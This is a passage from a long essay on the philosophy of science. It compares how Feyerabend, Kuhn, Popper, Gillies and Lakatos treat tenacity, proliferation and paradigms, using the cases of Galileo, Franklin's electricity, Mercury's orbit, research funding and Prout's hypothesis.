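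Tycho thought that this made the stars absurdly large. If a star has parallax p and its disc has apparent width θ, both in radians, then the star is 1/p times as far away as the Sun, and its true width is θ/p times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Tycho judged a star of middling brightness to be about one arcminute wide. If its parallax was no more than one arcminute, the star had to be at least as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, which is more than a hundred times the Sun's width.

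The argument was sound except for the value of θ. The eye, the air and the bending of light at the edge of the lens produced the discs that observers saw, and physicists explained the last of these effects only in the nineteenth century. In 1838, 295 years after Copernicus published his theory, Friedrich Bessel announced a parallax of 0.3 arcseconds for the star 61 Cygni. That angle is nearly two hundred times smaller than anything Tycho could have detected, and about as wide as a small coin seen from 13 kilometres.

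Astronomers did not have to rely on tenacity for all of those 295 years. Most had accepted that the Earth moves by the early eighteenth century because of Newton's mechanics, and in 1728 the English astronomer James Bradley found further evidence of this motion while looking for parallax. Over a year the stars shift by up to 20 arcseconds to either side because the Earth's motion changes the apparent direction of their light. Even so, anyone who had dropped Copernicus's theory at its first conflict with observation would have dropped it in the sixteenth century.

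Galileo's case shows that persisting with a theory against the evidence can be right, but not how often it is, because Feyerabend chose a theory that won. The defenders of a stationary Earth were tenacious too, and for a long time they could point out that astronomers had not observed stellar parallax.

### What historians dispute

Historians have objected that Galileo had better reasons than Feyerabend allowed. He did not have to introduce the idea of shared motion by stealth, because the French scholar Nicole Oresme had used a moving ship to illustrate it in the fourteenth century, and Copernicus had compared the turning Earth to a ship leaving harbour. Peter Machamer disputed Feyerabend's history at length in 1973. In the same year Stillman Drake published some of Galileo's notes, which Drake dated to about 1608. They record how far balls flew after rolling down a slope and off the edge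 of a table. The distances are within a few percent of those calculated by assuming that the balls keep their horizontal speed. If Drake read the notes correctly, Galileo had tested his law of motion long before he used it against the tower argument, although he never published the experiment.

Alan Chalmers made a similar objection about the telescope. Bright objects in a dark sky look too large to the naked eye, and Galileo could show this without a telescope, for example by looking at a planet through a small hole or in twilight. An opponent of Copernicus could have checked this and concluded that naked-eye estimates of the size of Mars were unreliable.

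Feyerabend also made the stronger claim, quoted in Experimental History's *The Anarchist and the Hockey Stick*, that the scientific part of the Church's judgment against Galileo was "correct when based on the facts, the theories and the standards of the time". The scientific question was certainly still open. As late as 1651 the Jesuit astronomer Giovanni Battista Riccioli listed 49 arguments for a moving Earth and 77 against. But that doesn't make a verdict for one side correct. Galileo's telescope had shown that Venus goes through a full set of phases, which refuted Ptolemy's Earth-centred system but not Tycho's compromise, in which the planets circled the Sun and the Sun circled the Earth.

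If the historians are right, Galileo broke the rule that scientists should drop a theory when observations contradict it, but he still relied on argument. He said which assumptions he blamed and why, and he proposed replacements that others could test. That the auxiliary sciences lag behind a new theory is still a good reason for tenacity. Feyerabend also suggested that Galileo needed trickery until those sciences caught up, but that claim has much less support.

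### What Feyerabend meant by the slogan

The slogan appeared in the 1970 essay version of *Against Method* and became famous with the 1975 book, where Feyerabend wrote that "the only principle that does not inhibit progress is: anything goes". The book was meant to be half of a debate with Lakatos, who died in 1974 before writing his reply. Feyerabend published his own half, which he later called a letter to a friend, full of the irony the two men enjoyed. In a later preface he denied that "anything goes" was a principle he held and called it "the terrified exclamation of a rationalist who takes a closer look at history".

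On this account the slogan is the end of a reductio, an argument that accepts an opponent's demand in order to show that it leads to absurdity:

1. A rationalist wants a rule that scientists should follow in all circumstances.
2. For any informative rule, history contains a development that the rationalist admires and that the rule would have hindered. The rule against keeping refuted theories would have hindered Galileo.
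3. The only rule that survives every case is one that excludes nothing.
4. Such a rule gives no guidance, so the rationalist should give up the demand for universal rules.

Someone who accepts all four steps can still use rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the slogan to mean that every methodological rule has only limited validity, a conclusion Feyerabend reached in 1967 by generalising from his criticisms of Popper. The philosopher Krzysztof Kilian interprets it as fallibilism about methods. In *Understanding Reality*, Munévar, Kilian and Malec (2023) summarise his argument that scientists' methods are as provisional as their theories. Lloyd (1996) quotes Feyerabend's comparison of the anarchist to an undercover agent who joins in "the game of Reason" only to weaken Reason's authority, a comparison that fits a reductio well.

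John Preston took the anarchism literally, arguing that Feyerabend lost faith in Popper's philosophy and became a sceptic and relativist after 1970. *Will the Popperian Feyerabend please step forward*, a reply to Preston, argues that Feyerabend rejected Popper's particular method but stayed committed to criticism and progress, and that using many methods does not imply scepticism or relativism. The literal reading also conflicts with the 1992 preface, where Feyerabend said that he did not want to replace old, dogmatic principles with new, more libertarian ones. But the sentence from the 1975 book reads like a plain assertion, so Feyerabend is partly to blame for that reading. In *Interpreting Feyerabend*, Bschir and Shaw observe that his detractors often mention only the slogan when they refer to his thought.

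Shaw (2017), in *Was Feyerabend an anarchist?*, argues that Feyerabend had a positive view of how scientists should work, made up of proliferation and tenacity. This reading explains why he kept arguing for the two norms, which a pure satirist would not have needed to do. But his own reductio also applies to the norms. If every rule has exceptions, scientists should sometimes drop a troubled theory quickly and sometimes not invent rivals. Feyerabend could accept this, since he had called tenacity a "principle" only as an aid to memory.

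The reductio depends mostly on its second step. Laudan replied to arguments of this kind that a methodological rule is a claim about which means serve which ends. An exception refutes the claim that the rule always works, but scientists may still have good reason to follow it if it works more often than the alternatives. If Feyerabend believed only that rules have limited validity, he could agree, but he would still deny that anyone can state the limits in advance. He compared scientists to architects whom others can judge only after the building is finished, when it stands or falls. He also argued that standards "make sense only in a world that has a certain structure", in a passage quoted in *Feyerabend's well-ordered science* (Shaw, 2018). Since scientists are still finding out what structure the world has, their standards may turn out to be wrong along with their theories. To find the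 limits of a method, they need to try another one, which extends proliferation from theories to methods.

### Cranks and wasted effort

Even a limited version of Feyerabend's view has to answer a practical objection that Peter Achinstein, Preston and Laudan have pressed in different forms. If anyone may propose any rival and keep it despite any evidence, cranks get the same protection as Galileo, and they use up time and money that better ideas need. Newton complained in 1672, in a passage Feyerabend himself quoted, that people can go on contriving hypotheses for ever, each leading to new difficulties. Peirce warned that a scientist who examined every foolish theory he could imagine would need a miracle to reach the true one. Shaw, though sympathetic to Feyerabend, cites Achinstein and concedes that Feyerabend's case for pursuing unlikely theories sometimes seems to rest on mere logical possibility.

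Proliferation involves pursuing a theory, which means working on it because it is promising, without necessarily accepting it as true. A physicist can develop a rival to relativity and still trust relativity to correct the clocks on navigation satellites. This distinction addresses the fear that people will believe anything, but not the objection that proliferation is wasteful.

Feyerabend had also proposed a test for cranks in a 1964 paper, *Realism and Instrumentalism*. He said that cranks differ from serious thinkers in how they defend an idea, not in which idea they defend. A crank is content to defend the idea in its original, undeveloped form and won't admit that the cases favouring the other side are a problem. A serious thinker knows the difficulties, responds to objections, and develops the idea until it can be tested where it looks weakest. Feyerabend's example was someone who wants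 to give Aristotle's physics another chance. His colleagues can ignore him if he merely asserts that Aristotle was right, but they should be grateful for the unusual idea if he starts building a new Aristotelian dynamics that takes account of modern astronomy and microphysics.

Galileo passes the test easily, because he stated the tower argument in full and built a new dynamics to answer it. Dayton Miller also passes, because he spent decades improving his measurements of the ether drift, but he was wrong. The test therefore separates serious work from idle assertion, but not promising ideas from hopeless ones. It answers the complaint about cranks better than the complaint about waste, since an industrious person can spend a career and a large budget on a dead end. It also doesn't specify when to stop, and Feyerabend argued against Lakatos that no general rule could set a time limit.

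Feyerabend's 1970 essay still contains something close to this test. He wrote that science need not suppress "even the most outlandish product of the human brain", but he still expected people to develop their ideas under criticism. The remark about architects does not prevent him from keeping the test either, because the test applies to work already done and does not forecast success.

Scholars disagree about how deeply Feyerabend's aims later changed. Brown and Kidd (2016), in *Introduction: Reappraising Paul Feyerabend*, report that Preston sees a break around 1970, while Eric Oberheim sees a lasting commitment to pluralism. Brown and Kidd take a middle position and treat the 1975 book as transitional. On their account, Feyerabend derived proliferation from the importance of criticism in his early work. From around 1978, he started instead from the way of life that a community accepts,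 and a community could reject the idea that everyone must value criticism.

The crank test depends on that value. Feyerabend could still use the test as a rule of thumb within science, where people put forward theories for others to examine. He could not use it against a healer or a religious community that had never agreed to test its beliefs against rival ones. This limit matters because healers say that their treatments work, and science also studies such claims. A patient choosing between two treatments has reason to ask how each side has dealt with its failures, whatever tradition it belongs to.

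### Happiness as a separate argument

Feyerabend also defended proliferation and tenacity as good for the individual, whether or not they produce better theories. In the 1970 essay he took the happiness and full development of the individual to be the highest value, and he valued truth and courage only so far as they helped some individual to flourish. Proliferation allows people to follow their inclinations, and tenacity encourages them to develop what they find. He called it a "happy coincidence" that the two norms also seemed to advance science. He later said that his main reason for writing *Against Method* had been humanitarian, not intellectual.

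He drew here on John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* that people come to hold even a true opinion as a prejudice if nobody contests it. On this argument, even if a field would progress faster by silencing its eccentrics, that would not settle whether it should, because silencing them would take away part of their freedom.

But the freedom to hold and develop an idea does not entitle anyone to other people's money. A person can try to revive Aristotle's physics at home if others leave them alone, but a particle accelerator needs thousands of people to pay for it, and their happiness counts too. Concern for happiness can also be a reason to pursue fewer theories. People with a disease may be better off if doctors concentrate on the treatment most likely to work than if each doctor follows a personal inclination.

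Shaw (2021), in *Feyerabend, funding, and the freedom of science*, points out that from the 1970s onwards Feyerabend argued against the freedom of science, which surprises readers who know only the slogan "anything goes". He wanted the public to take part in decisions about research, rather than let scientists do as they like with public funds, because citizens have to live with the results and because he thought scientists "only know more details" and are no better than anyone else at judging which work will succeed. This last claim is doubtful, because one of those details may be that others have tried a similar idea and failed, and knowing that can save a great deal of money. Public control could also reduce the variety of research if most citizens disliked unusual ideas, so Feyerabend wanted to protect minorities, among whom he counted scientists.

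### Who should pay for rivals

Shaw tries to turn the two norms into advice for funders. Funders usually choose the results they want and then support the projects most likely to produce them, which assumes they can predict roughly what research will find. Shaw thinks this approach works only in established fields and urgent cases. Early in the twentieth century, for instance, a funder would have connected research on heat radiation with quantum theory, but that research later became essential to understanding climate change as well.

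Peer reviewers are not much help with unusual proposals. Shaw cites an analysis of 32,546 applications to the US National Institutes of Health in which novelty independently contributed only 1.4 points, compared with 6.7 for significance. Other studies found that separate panels often disagreed about which proposals deserved support.

Feyerabend said that science needs a balance of tenacity and proliferation but did not say how to find it. Shaw takes a method from Peirce, who noticed that a new field produces important results cheaply at first, but later results cost more and more. In the early days of chemistry, William Wollaston could make major discoveries with a few test tubes on a tea tray, and by Peirce's time a thousand chemists with elaborate equipment could not match them. Shaw concludes that funders should support an established line of research while it still yields steady returns,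 then reduce their support without ending it, because a neglected theory may recover. He admits that the economic evidence is too messy to base policy on.

Shaw favours a lottery for new projects, an idea other philosophers had already proposed. Reviewers would remove crank proposals, and every remaining proposal would have an equal chance. This would save some of the considerable labour of ranking. Researchers spent an estimated 550 working years on the proposals submitted to Australia's medical research council in one month of 2012. But a lottery suits proliferation better than tenacity, because a project with a one in five chance in each round has less than a one in a hundred chance of winning three rounds in a row. Shaw therefore proposes a separate system for projects that have already begun, with long-term grants or many smaller ones.

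The weak point is the removal of the cranks. Shaw believes reviewers can identify them with few doubtful cases, but Ptolemy had called the motion of the Earth "entirely ridiculous", and most astronomers in 1600 would probably have rejected a Copernican proposal for its content. Reviewers would do better with Feyerabend's 1964 test, checking whether applicants understand the strongest evidence against their idea and have a plan for dealing with it. A Copernican in 1600 could have passed by naming the tower argument and the missing parallax, and by proposing to work on dynamics.

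## Electricity before and after Franklin: Kuhn's case for commitment

Kuhn thought a science advances fastest when its members stop arguing about foundations and work on one theory together. One of his main examples was the study of electricity, which had many rival theories in the first half of the eighteenth century. Feyerabend's norm of proliferation recommends having many rival theories, but Kuhn regarded this as a sign that the field was immature.

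Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, sorted electrical researchers before Franklin into three groups. One group treated attraction and the production of electricity by rubbing as the basic effects. They regarded repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound and put off explaining conduction, which Stephen Gray had discovered in 1729. A second group thought repulsion was as basic as attraction but found conduction just as hard to explain. A third pictured electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, which explained conduction but made attraction and repulsion hard to explain. Since the groups had no common starting point, each author had to rebuild the subject from its foundations.

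Experimenters who thought electricity was a fluid tried to bottle it, which led in 1745 and 1746 to the Leyden jar, a glass jar of water that could store enough electricity to give a violent shock. The jar worked best when someone held it, even though one might expect a hand, which conducts electricity, to let the fluid escape.

Benjamin Franklin explained this by supposing that every body normally holds a certain amount of a single electrical fluid, whose particles repel one another. The fluid cannot pass through glass, but its repulsion can. Adding an amount q to the inside of the jar therefore pushes an equal amount out of the outer surface, through the hand and into the ground. The inside then has a surplus of q and the outside a deficit of q, so the jar holds no more fluid in total than before. If this is right, a jar on an insulating stand should take almost no charge, because the fluid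 on the outside cannot escape. A cork hung on a silk thread between wires from the two surfaces should also swing back and forth, carrying fluid across a little at a time, until the jar is discharged. Franklin observed both effects.

Franklin's theory had an anomaly of its own, since he could not explain why two bodies that are short of fluid repel each other. Franz Aepinus removed the difficulty in 1759 by assuming that the particles of ordinary matter also repel one another. Many researchers had already adopted the theory by then. Schindler points out in *Normal Science* that they had good reason to, because it explained nearly all the known effects better than its competitors did.

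Kuhn called an achievement like Franklin's a paradigm. He used the word loosely, and the philosopher Margaret Masterman counted at least twenty-one senses of it in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. The two that matter most here are a solved problem that other scientists imitate and the whole set of commitments that a community shares, including its theories, instruments and standards. Normal science is the solving of puzzles within a paradigm, and Kuhn argued that it matters to scientists because its results add to the paradigm's scope and precision. In a scientific revolution, a community replaces its paradigm with an incompatible one.

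Charles-Augustin de Coulomb's measurements of 1785 are a good example of normal science. He let two small charged balls repel each other and measured the force by how far it twisted a fine wire. When the balls were 36 degrees apart on his scale, the wire was twisted by 36 degrees. Halving the separation to 18 degrees took a twist of 144 degrees, four times as much, as a force proportional to 1/r² requires. At 8.5 degrees, the twist was 575.5 degrees. The law gives roughly 646, but Coulomb accepted the result as agreement. Kuhn argued that nobody would have built such an apparatus without already believing that each particle of electrical fluid acts on every other at a distance.

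The agreement was less complete than Kuhn's account suggests. In 1759 Robert Symmer proposed that there were two electrical fluids, and Coulomb preferred that view. Researchers could agree on what to measure and how charge behaves without agreeing on how many fluids there were.

### The argument for dogma

Kuhn made his case for commitment in "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research", which he delivered as a paper in 1961 and published in 1963.

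1. Nature offers far more facts than anyone could collect. Commitment to a paradigm directs attention to the facts that are worth measuring and suggests which instruments to build.
2. Scientists who trust the foundations need not defend them in every publication. They can take on detailed and expensive work that would make little sense if they thought the theory was probably wrong.
3. Detailed work leads to precise expectations, and the more precise an expectation is, the smaller the departure from it that scientists can notice.
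4. Committed scientists do not abandon the theory at the first departure. They try everything the paradigm allows in order to remove it.
5. If the problem survives their best efforts, they have good reason to suspect the paradigm and not only their own skill. Commitment therefore helps to bring about the changes of theory that it seems to resist.

Astronomy shows the later steps more clearly than electricity does. In the 1840s Newton's theory was precise enough to show that Uranus was slightly out of place. Astronomers kept the theory, calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to cause the discrepancy, and found Neptune in 1846. Gillies uses this discovery to answer people who think normal science must be dull. Mercury's orbit also disagreed with Newton's theory, turning about 43 arcseconds a century faster than the theory allowed, a difference that would take more than 8,000 years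 to add up to one degree. Nobody could have noticed this without an exact theory, but in this case no correction within the theory removed the discrepancy. General relativity explained it in 1915.

Kuhn's argument strongly supports commitment to a theory, but it doesn't show that everyone should commit to the same one. Someone who works on one theory for years gets the benefits of focus whether or not another group is doing the same with a rival. Chang (2024), in *Feyerabend and Kuhn on Monism and Pluralism*, makes this point by distinguishing two forms of pluralism. In tolerant pluralism, several schools work separately. In interactive pluralism, they compete, borrow from each other or combine their results. Chang sees no reason why Kuhn needed one paradigm to have a monopoly, since tolerant pluralism gives each school the protection it needs for normal science.

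Kuhn could reply that a field has a limited number of people and instruments, so each additional school leaves fewer of both for the others. He compared changing paradigms to changing the tools in a factory and wrote that "retooling is an extravagance" to be saved for occasions that demand it. The comparison fits a whole field that changes at once, but it is a weaker argument against having a few people keep a second set of tools in working order.

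Feyerabend had found another gap in Kuhn's case when he read the draft of Kuhn's book. He argued that normal science finds anomalies only where the paradigm directs attention, and gave Brownian motion as an example. He wrote to Kuhn that anyone who welcomes crises because they lead to better theories should also welcome rival theories that bring crises on sooner. In the same letters, which Chang discusses at length, he listed three causes of a crisis: failure to fit nature into the paradigm, conflict with a successful alternative, and unclear ideas within the paradigm itself. He suspected that every crisis involved all three.

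Feyerabend also disputed Kuhn's diagnosis of immature fields. Kuhn had described the study of light before 1700, like early electrical research, as a contest between schools. Feyerabend answered that the trouble was the schools' untestable claims, not their number. Gillies identifies this criticism as thoroughly Popperian, and Feyerabend had dropped it by 1970. Applied to electricity, it offers another explanation of Franklin's success. Franklin's theory predicted what would happen to an insulated jar and a hanging cork, and its rivals could have been tested in the same way if they had been as definite. Because agreement and testable predictions arrived together in the 1750s, we cannot tell from this history which did more to speed up research.

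### Is the dogma in the training or in the research?

Kuhn's choice of the word "dogma" harmed his argument. Many textbooks still describe his normal scientist as dogmatic and uncritical, which Schindler argues is a mistake. Kuhn never called normal science "dogmatic" in his 1962 book, and he refused to let the 1963 paper be reprinted. When the organisers of a 1965 London colloquium put "dogma" in the title of his session, he agreed to take part only if they renamed it "Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge".

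Schindler reads Kuhn as placing dogmatism mainly in scientists' training. Kuhn wrote that students believe the theories they learn "on the authority of teacher and text", without weighing the evidence. They solve textbook problems for years, see mostly the paradigm's successes, and read few research papers until they begin a doctorate. Beginners cannot yet judge the theory they are learning, so some trust is unavoidable. Once they become researchers, they can decide whether the theory deserves their support.

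Schindler describes researchers' commitment to a paradigm as epistemically justified and pragmatic. It is epistemically justified because the paradigm's record of solving problems gives them some reason to expect more solutions. It is pragmatic because every theory conflicts with some observations, so researchers would have no theory left if they rejected each one that did. They would also get little done if they stopped to investigate every anomaly. Astronomers were therefore not being dogmatic when they kept using Newton's theory while looking hard for an explanation of Mercury's orbit.

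The reading fits most, but not quite all, of what Kuhn wrote. Schindler concedes that the 1963 paper applies the word to normal science once, and in 1970 Kuhn spoke of scientists "abandoning critical discourse". Kuhn also wrote that scientists are often intolerant of theories invented by others. Schindler thinks this intolerance is understandable when a paradigm has been successful and the newcomers have achieved little.

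But Kuhn's defence of commitment holds only if no better alternative is available. Feyerabend's objection is strongest here, because the availability of an alternative depends partly on whether anyone has been free to develop one. If scientists discourage rivals because the paradigm has none worth considering, they cannot count the lack of good rivals as further evidence for it. The paradigm's record of solved problems is still evidence that it works, but not that it works better than a theory nobody has tried to build.

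### What Popper conceded

Popper's *Normal Science and its Dangers* appeared in 1970 in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, a collection of papers connected with the London colloquium. In it he admitted that he had been only dimly aware of normal science before Kuhn described it. He accepted that it exists but disliked it, because he thought the normal scientist had been badly taught and was "a victim of indoctrination" who had learned a technique without asking why it works. A friend had complained to him in about 1933 that engineering students wanted only facts they could apply with a good conscience, and found unsettled theories disturbing. Popper wrote that if this attitude became normal among scientists, it would endanger science and even civilisation.

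Yet Popper also said that science needs some dogmatism, because if we give in to criticism too easily, we "shall never find out where the ...". This argument for tenacity resembles Kuhn's. Schindler finds it hard to reconcile with Popper's demand that scientists reject a theory when observations contradict it, and Popper did not say how much dogmatism is enough. But he objected to Kuhn's picture of one dogma ruling a whole field for a long time. He could accept a stubborn scientist as long as others were free to attack the theory.

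Popper thought the history supported his view. He accepted that Kuhn's pattern of one ruling theory followed by a revolution fitted astronomy fairly well, but he argued that it did not fit the study of matter. Since antiquity, some thinkers had held that matter is continuous, others had held that it consists of atoms, and still others had tried to combine the two ideas. Popper thought this long debate had been fruitful.

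Popper traced the disagreement to a claim about logic. He understood Kuhn to hold that scientists can argue rationally only if they share a framework of assumptions, a view Popper called "The Myth of the Framework". He admitted that discussion across frameworks is difficult, but he thought scientists could learn a second theory just as people can learn a second language very unlike their first.

### Feyerabend's three difficulties

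Feyerabend's contribution to the volume was harsher than Popper's. He complained that he could not tell whether Kuhn was describing how scientists behave or telling them how they should. He also pointed out that safe-breakers solve puzzles, so puzzle-solving alone cannot make an activity scientific. Kuhn replied that he meant his account as both description and advice, because scientists do work this way and it serves them well. Gillies accepts the reply, but three other difficulties were more serious.

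Feyerabend asked how a revolution can be an improvement if the old and new paradigms are incommensurable, a word both he and Kuhn had used in 1962. Two theories are incommensurable when their concepts, and often the problems and standards their supporters care about, differ so much that nobody can translate one theory fully into the other or rank them on a neutral scale. For instance, heating a sealed body leaves its mass unchanged in Newton's physics but increases it very slightly in Einstein's, so a Newtonian and a follower of Einstein do not mean quite the same thing by "mass".

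Kuhn answered that scientists have good reasons for choosing one theory over another, such as accuracy, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, though they can disagree about how well a theory meets each of these. Gillies finds the list rather arbitrary and thinks Kuhn never explained how to apply it to incommensurable theories. Popper answered more directly that Einstein's theory implies that Newton's is an excellent approximation in most cases, so the two can be compared.

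Popper is right that scientists can compare the accuracy of rival theories. An astronomer can record where Mercury appears against the stars without deciding what mass is, and then check which theory predicts its position better. Incommensurability does make comparison harder when the supporters of two theories disagree about which problems matter.

Feyerabend also questioned Kuhn's account of how revolutions begin. If normal science is as uniform as Kuhn says, he asked, "where do the competing theories come from?" Kuhn thought that scientists start to invent them once a crisis has begun. Chang takes Feyerabend's answer to be that a field should keep a store of different ideas to draw on. General relativity offers some support for each view. Einstein developed it when the existing theory of gravity was in trouble, but it took him about eight years, and he needed a geometry that Bernhard Riemann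 had introduced in 1854 and that mathematicians had kept available for their own purposes. Physicists did not need a ready-made rival, but they would have taken much longer if they had also had to invent the mathematics.

Last, Feyerabend questioned whether normal science had ever existed. Gillies thinks Kuhn's best evidence that it had is astronomy between about 1700 and 1900, when nearly everyone worked within Newton's mechanics. Lakatos had found two exceptions. In the 1740s Alexis Clairaut calculated that the Moon's orbit turned twice as fast as Newton's theory implied, and proposed adding a term in 1/r⁴ to the law of gravity, but his mathematics turned out to be wrong. Leonhard Euler concluded in a prize essay that Newtonian gravity could not explain a smaller discrepancy in the Moon's motion, but in 1787 Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that it could.

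Gillies concludes that Kuhn's description is nearly correct, since the paradigm was challenged only twice in two centuries. He adds that strictly enforcing the paradigm would have done no harm, because both problems had Newtonian solutions. There were more than two challenges, however. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that Mercury's orbit would make sense if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2. Hall was right that the law needed changing, though not in the way he proposed. Gillies draws the moderate conclusion that scientists should sometimes try hypotheses that contradict the paradigm, and that a community should tolerate some dissidents.

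### Three paradigms in nineteenth-century physics

Feyerabend cited the physics of the second third of the nineteenth century as evidence against the idea that a mature science has one paradigm. He counted three incompatible approaches. Mechanics explained phenomena by the motion of bodies, and its supporters extended it to heat through the kinetic theory. A separate theory of heat dealt only with measurable quantities and made no assumptions about hidden particles. Electrodynamics, begun by Michael Faraday and James Clerk Maxwell, described electric and magnetic fields.

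Kuhn replied briefly that until the twentieth century, scientists used theories of matter as tools rather than studying them, and specialists could choose different tools while each practised normal science. Gillies takes this to mean that a paradigm belongs to a particular subject. Astronomers could follow Newton while students of light followed the wave theory, without any conflict. To refute Kuhn, Feyerabend would have needed a subject in which a second paradigm challenged the dominant one, and Gillies thinks he never gave an example.

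Feyerabend had anticipated the reply. He denied that the approaches were independent and held that "it was their active interaction which brought about the downfall of classical physics". The origin of special relativity is an example. Maxwell's equations give light a speed of about 300,000 kilometres per second. In Newton's mechanics speeds add, so light can have exactly that speed only for an observer at rest in the ether. The Earth orbits the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, which should change the measured speed of light by up to one part in ten thousand. Physicists who used only one of the two theories would have had no reason to expect the effect that Michelson, Morley and Miller looked for. Einstein resolved the conflict in 1905 by keeping Maxwell's equations and changing the mechanics.

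The case supports part of what each side claimed. Physicists working in separate subjects built the precise theories that later conflicted, as we would expect from Kuhn's argument. But the anomaly came from a conflict between two successful theories, so work within either one alone would not have produced it. Gillies proposes the principle that when two fields have developed separately, bringing them together is often fruitful. He doesn't think this justifies inventing rivals on purpose, since Maxwell was not trying to overthrow Newton, and the kinetic theory began as an attempt to explain the laws of heat, not to correct them.

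Kuhn's reply also makes it hard to test his claim that each mature subject has one paradigm. If supporters can always treat two competing approaches as separate subjects, hardly any history could count against the claim. To test it, they would have to decide where a subject ends before looking for its paradigm. Chang offers cases that are harder to split into separate subjects. The particle and wave theories of light competed over the same subject for a long time, and nineteenth-century chemists used five different systems for describing atoms and molecules. He finds Kuhn's treatment of such examples disappointing.

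### Dividing the work

If science needs both commitment and criticism, perhaps different people should supply them. Rowbottom, in *Kuhn vs. Popper on Criticism and Dogmatism in Science*, thinks Kuhn and Popper were both wrong to expect every scientist to do much the same job at any given time. A group can have some members who solve puzzles within a theory and others who attack it. The debate is then about how many people should do each.

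The proposal makes sense of Popper's concession, since one stubborn scientist doesn't threaten a group that also contains critics. It also removes the psychological problem of asking one person to believe in a theory enough to spend ten years on it while trying to destroy it. Feyerabend described a similar division when he pictured science as an interplay of stubbornly held views.

A group needs both defenders and critics of a theory, but some members must also be able to change their minds, or at least the newcomers who choose a theory and the funders who support it must pay attention to both sides. Otherwise, the critics' work makes no difference. Chang's interactive pluralism includes this condition, since it lets people believe their own approach is superior as long as they still think the others are worth dealing with. The right proportion of defenders to critics is also hard to find,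 because it depends on how strong the theory is and how many resources it takes to test. Philosophers have built formal models to study this balance.

The roles also carry unequal rewards. Someone who solves an accepted puzzle has colleagues who understand the result and want to use it, while a critic may spend years on work that few people want to publish. A group that lets everyone choose freely may therefore end up with too few critics, particularly if the defenders control hiring.

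### When power imposes a paradigm

Gillies thinks Feyerabend's strongest argument against Kuhn concerns this kind of power. Social scientists had told Feyerabend they now knew they could turn their fields into sciences by restricting criticism, choosing one comprehensive theory, and making restless colleagues do "serious work". Feyerabend asked whether this was what Kuhn wanted.

Gillies extends the argument to the natural sciences. Suppose three theories have about equal support, but the followers of one hold the most powerful positions and give jobs, grants and space in leading journals only to people who accept it. Ambitious researchers adapt, the others leave, and after some years the field has a single paradigm and looks like normal science. Politicians can produce the same result by force. In the Soviet Union under Stalin, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko's doctrines replaced genetics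 as the basis of official biology.

Kuhn said that such social scientists had misunderstood him. No prescription can force a field to mature, he wrote, although maturity is "well worth waiting and struggling to attain". Gillies asks why people who are supposed to struggle for agreement should not simply impose it. Kuhn gave a better answer elsewhere in the same reply, where he insisted that scientists cannot force nature into any set of concepts they like. An arbitrary theory will not keep producing solved puzzles. But this check can be slow. Lysenko's doctrines became official in 1948 and kept that protection until the mid-1960s, despite their failures.

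Gillies's own solution, which he calls empirical rationalism, is to ask how well the evidence confirms each theory. A community accepts a paradigm legitimately if the paradigm is much better confirmed than its predecessor, and the community then has good reason to continue with normal science. Lysenko's biology would fail this test. The test works less well for academic politics, because power also affects what evidence exists. If only the followers of T receive grants, only T will acquire new experimental successes, and after twenty years it may really be better confirmed than T′ and T″. Someone who looked only at the published evidence would then approve a choice that began as an abuse of power. A fairer assessment would also consider how much work each theory had received.

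*The Constraining Influence of the Revolutionary* argues from four historical cases that innovators often stifle progress if they stay in their field after their first great contribution. These four selected cases make the idea plausible, but they can't show how often leading scientists hold back rivals, because nobody knows how the fields would have developed without these people.

The economists Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin approached this comparison in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). The title alludes to Planck's remark that new ideas win when their opponents die. They identified 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research, and marked out the small subfields in which each had worked, using an algorithm that finds related articles in the medical database PubMed. They compared these subfields with similar ones whose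 leading scientist was still alive. The timing of an early death has little to do with whether a theory is yielding fewer new ideas, so a difference that appears afterwards probably results from the death.

After a leader died, their former collaborators published much less in the subfield. Articles by people who had never collaborated with the leader rose by a little over 8 percent compared with the other subfields. These additional articles drew on a different literature and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. Many of the authors came from outside the subfield and had not been established competitors of the leader.

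These results support Gillies's worry in a modified form. Few of the leaders were editing journals or sitting on grant committees when they died, so most were probably not blocking rivals in the way his example describes. Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they did not want to challenge a dominant figure or doubted they would get a hearing. Newcomers were also less likely to arrive where the leader's former collaborators held influential positions or formed a close-knit group.

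The study shows that a leading scientist can reduce the variety of research without intending to suppress anyone. For Rowbottom's division of labour, this means that permission to criticise is not enough. If outsiders avoid a field because of who leads it, funders who want critics may have to offer them positions and grants that the leader and close colleagues do not control. The study does not show that the leaders were wrong, or that a new paradigm replaced theirs. Citations measure attention more directly than truth, the subfields were far smaller than Newtonian astronomy, and the average increase was only 8 percent.

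## Prout's hypothesis: Lakatos's rules for keeping a troubled programme

Gillies's test compares how well the evidence supports rival theories at a given time. Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, thought scientists could judge fairly only by looking at how a line of research develops over years or decades. One of his main examples was Prout's hypothesis about atoms, which conflicted with careful measurements for almost a century and then turned out to be partly right.

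### Why chlorine has an atomic weight of 35.45

In 1815 the physician William Prout argued in an anonymous paper that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole-number multiples of hydrogen's. He soon suggested that this was because all atoms consist of hydrogen. Chlorine was the most awkward exception. Prout put its weight at exactly 36, but better measurements gave about 35.5.

Some chemists tried to save the hypothesis by choosing a smaller unit. Jean Charles Galissard de Marignac suggested half the weight of hydrogen, which suited chlorine, and Jean-Baptiste Dumas later went down to a quarter. A smaller unit made the hypothesis harder to refute but also less informative, because no measured weight can differ from the nearest multiple of a unit u by more than u/2. The largest possible difference is 0.5 when the unit is the weight of hydrogen, but only 0.125 when it is a quarter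 of that weight.

Lakatos told the later history in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). The Belgian chemist Jean Stas, frustrated by the exceptions, concluded in 1860 that Prout's theory was "without foundations". Marignac accepted Stas's figures but replied that imperfect methods might explain the differences. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell sided with Stas. He argued that if some hydrogen molecules were heavier than others, experimenters would be able to separate them, but they could not. In 1886 William Crookes correctly proposed that some atomic weights were only averages, but he wrongly thought that chemists could sort the different atoms of an element by repeated chemical separation.

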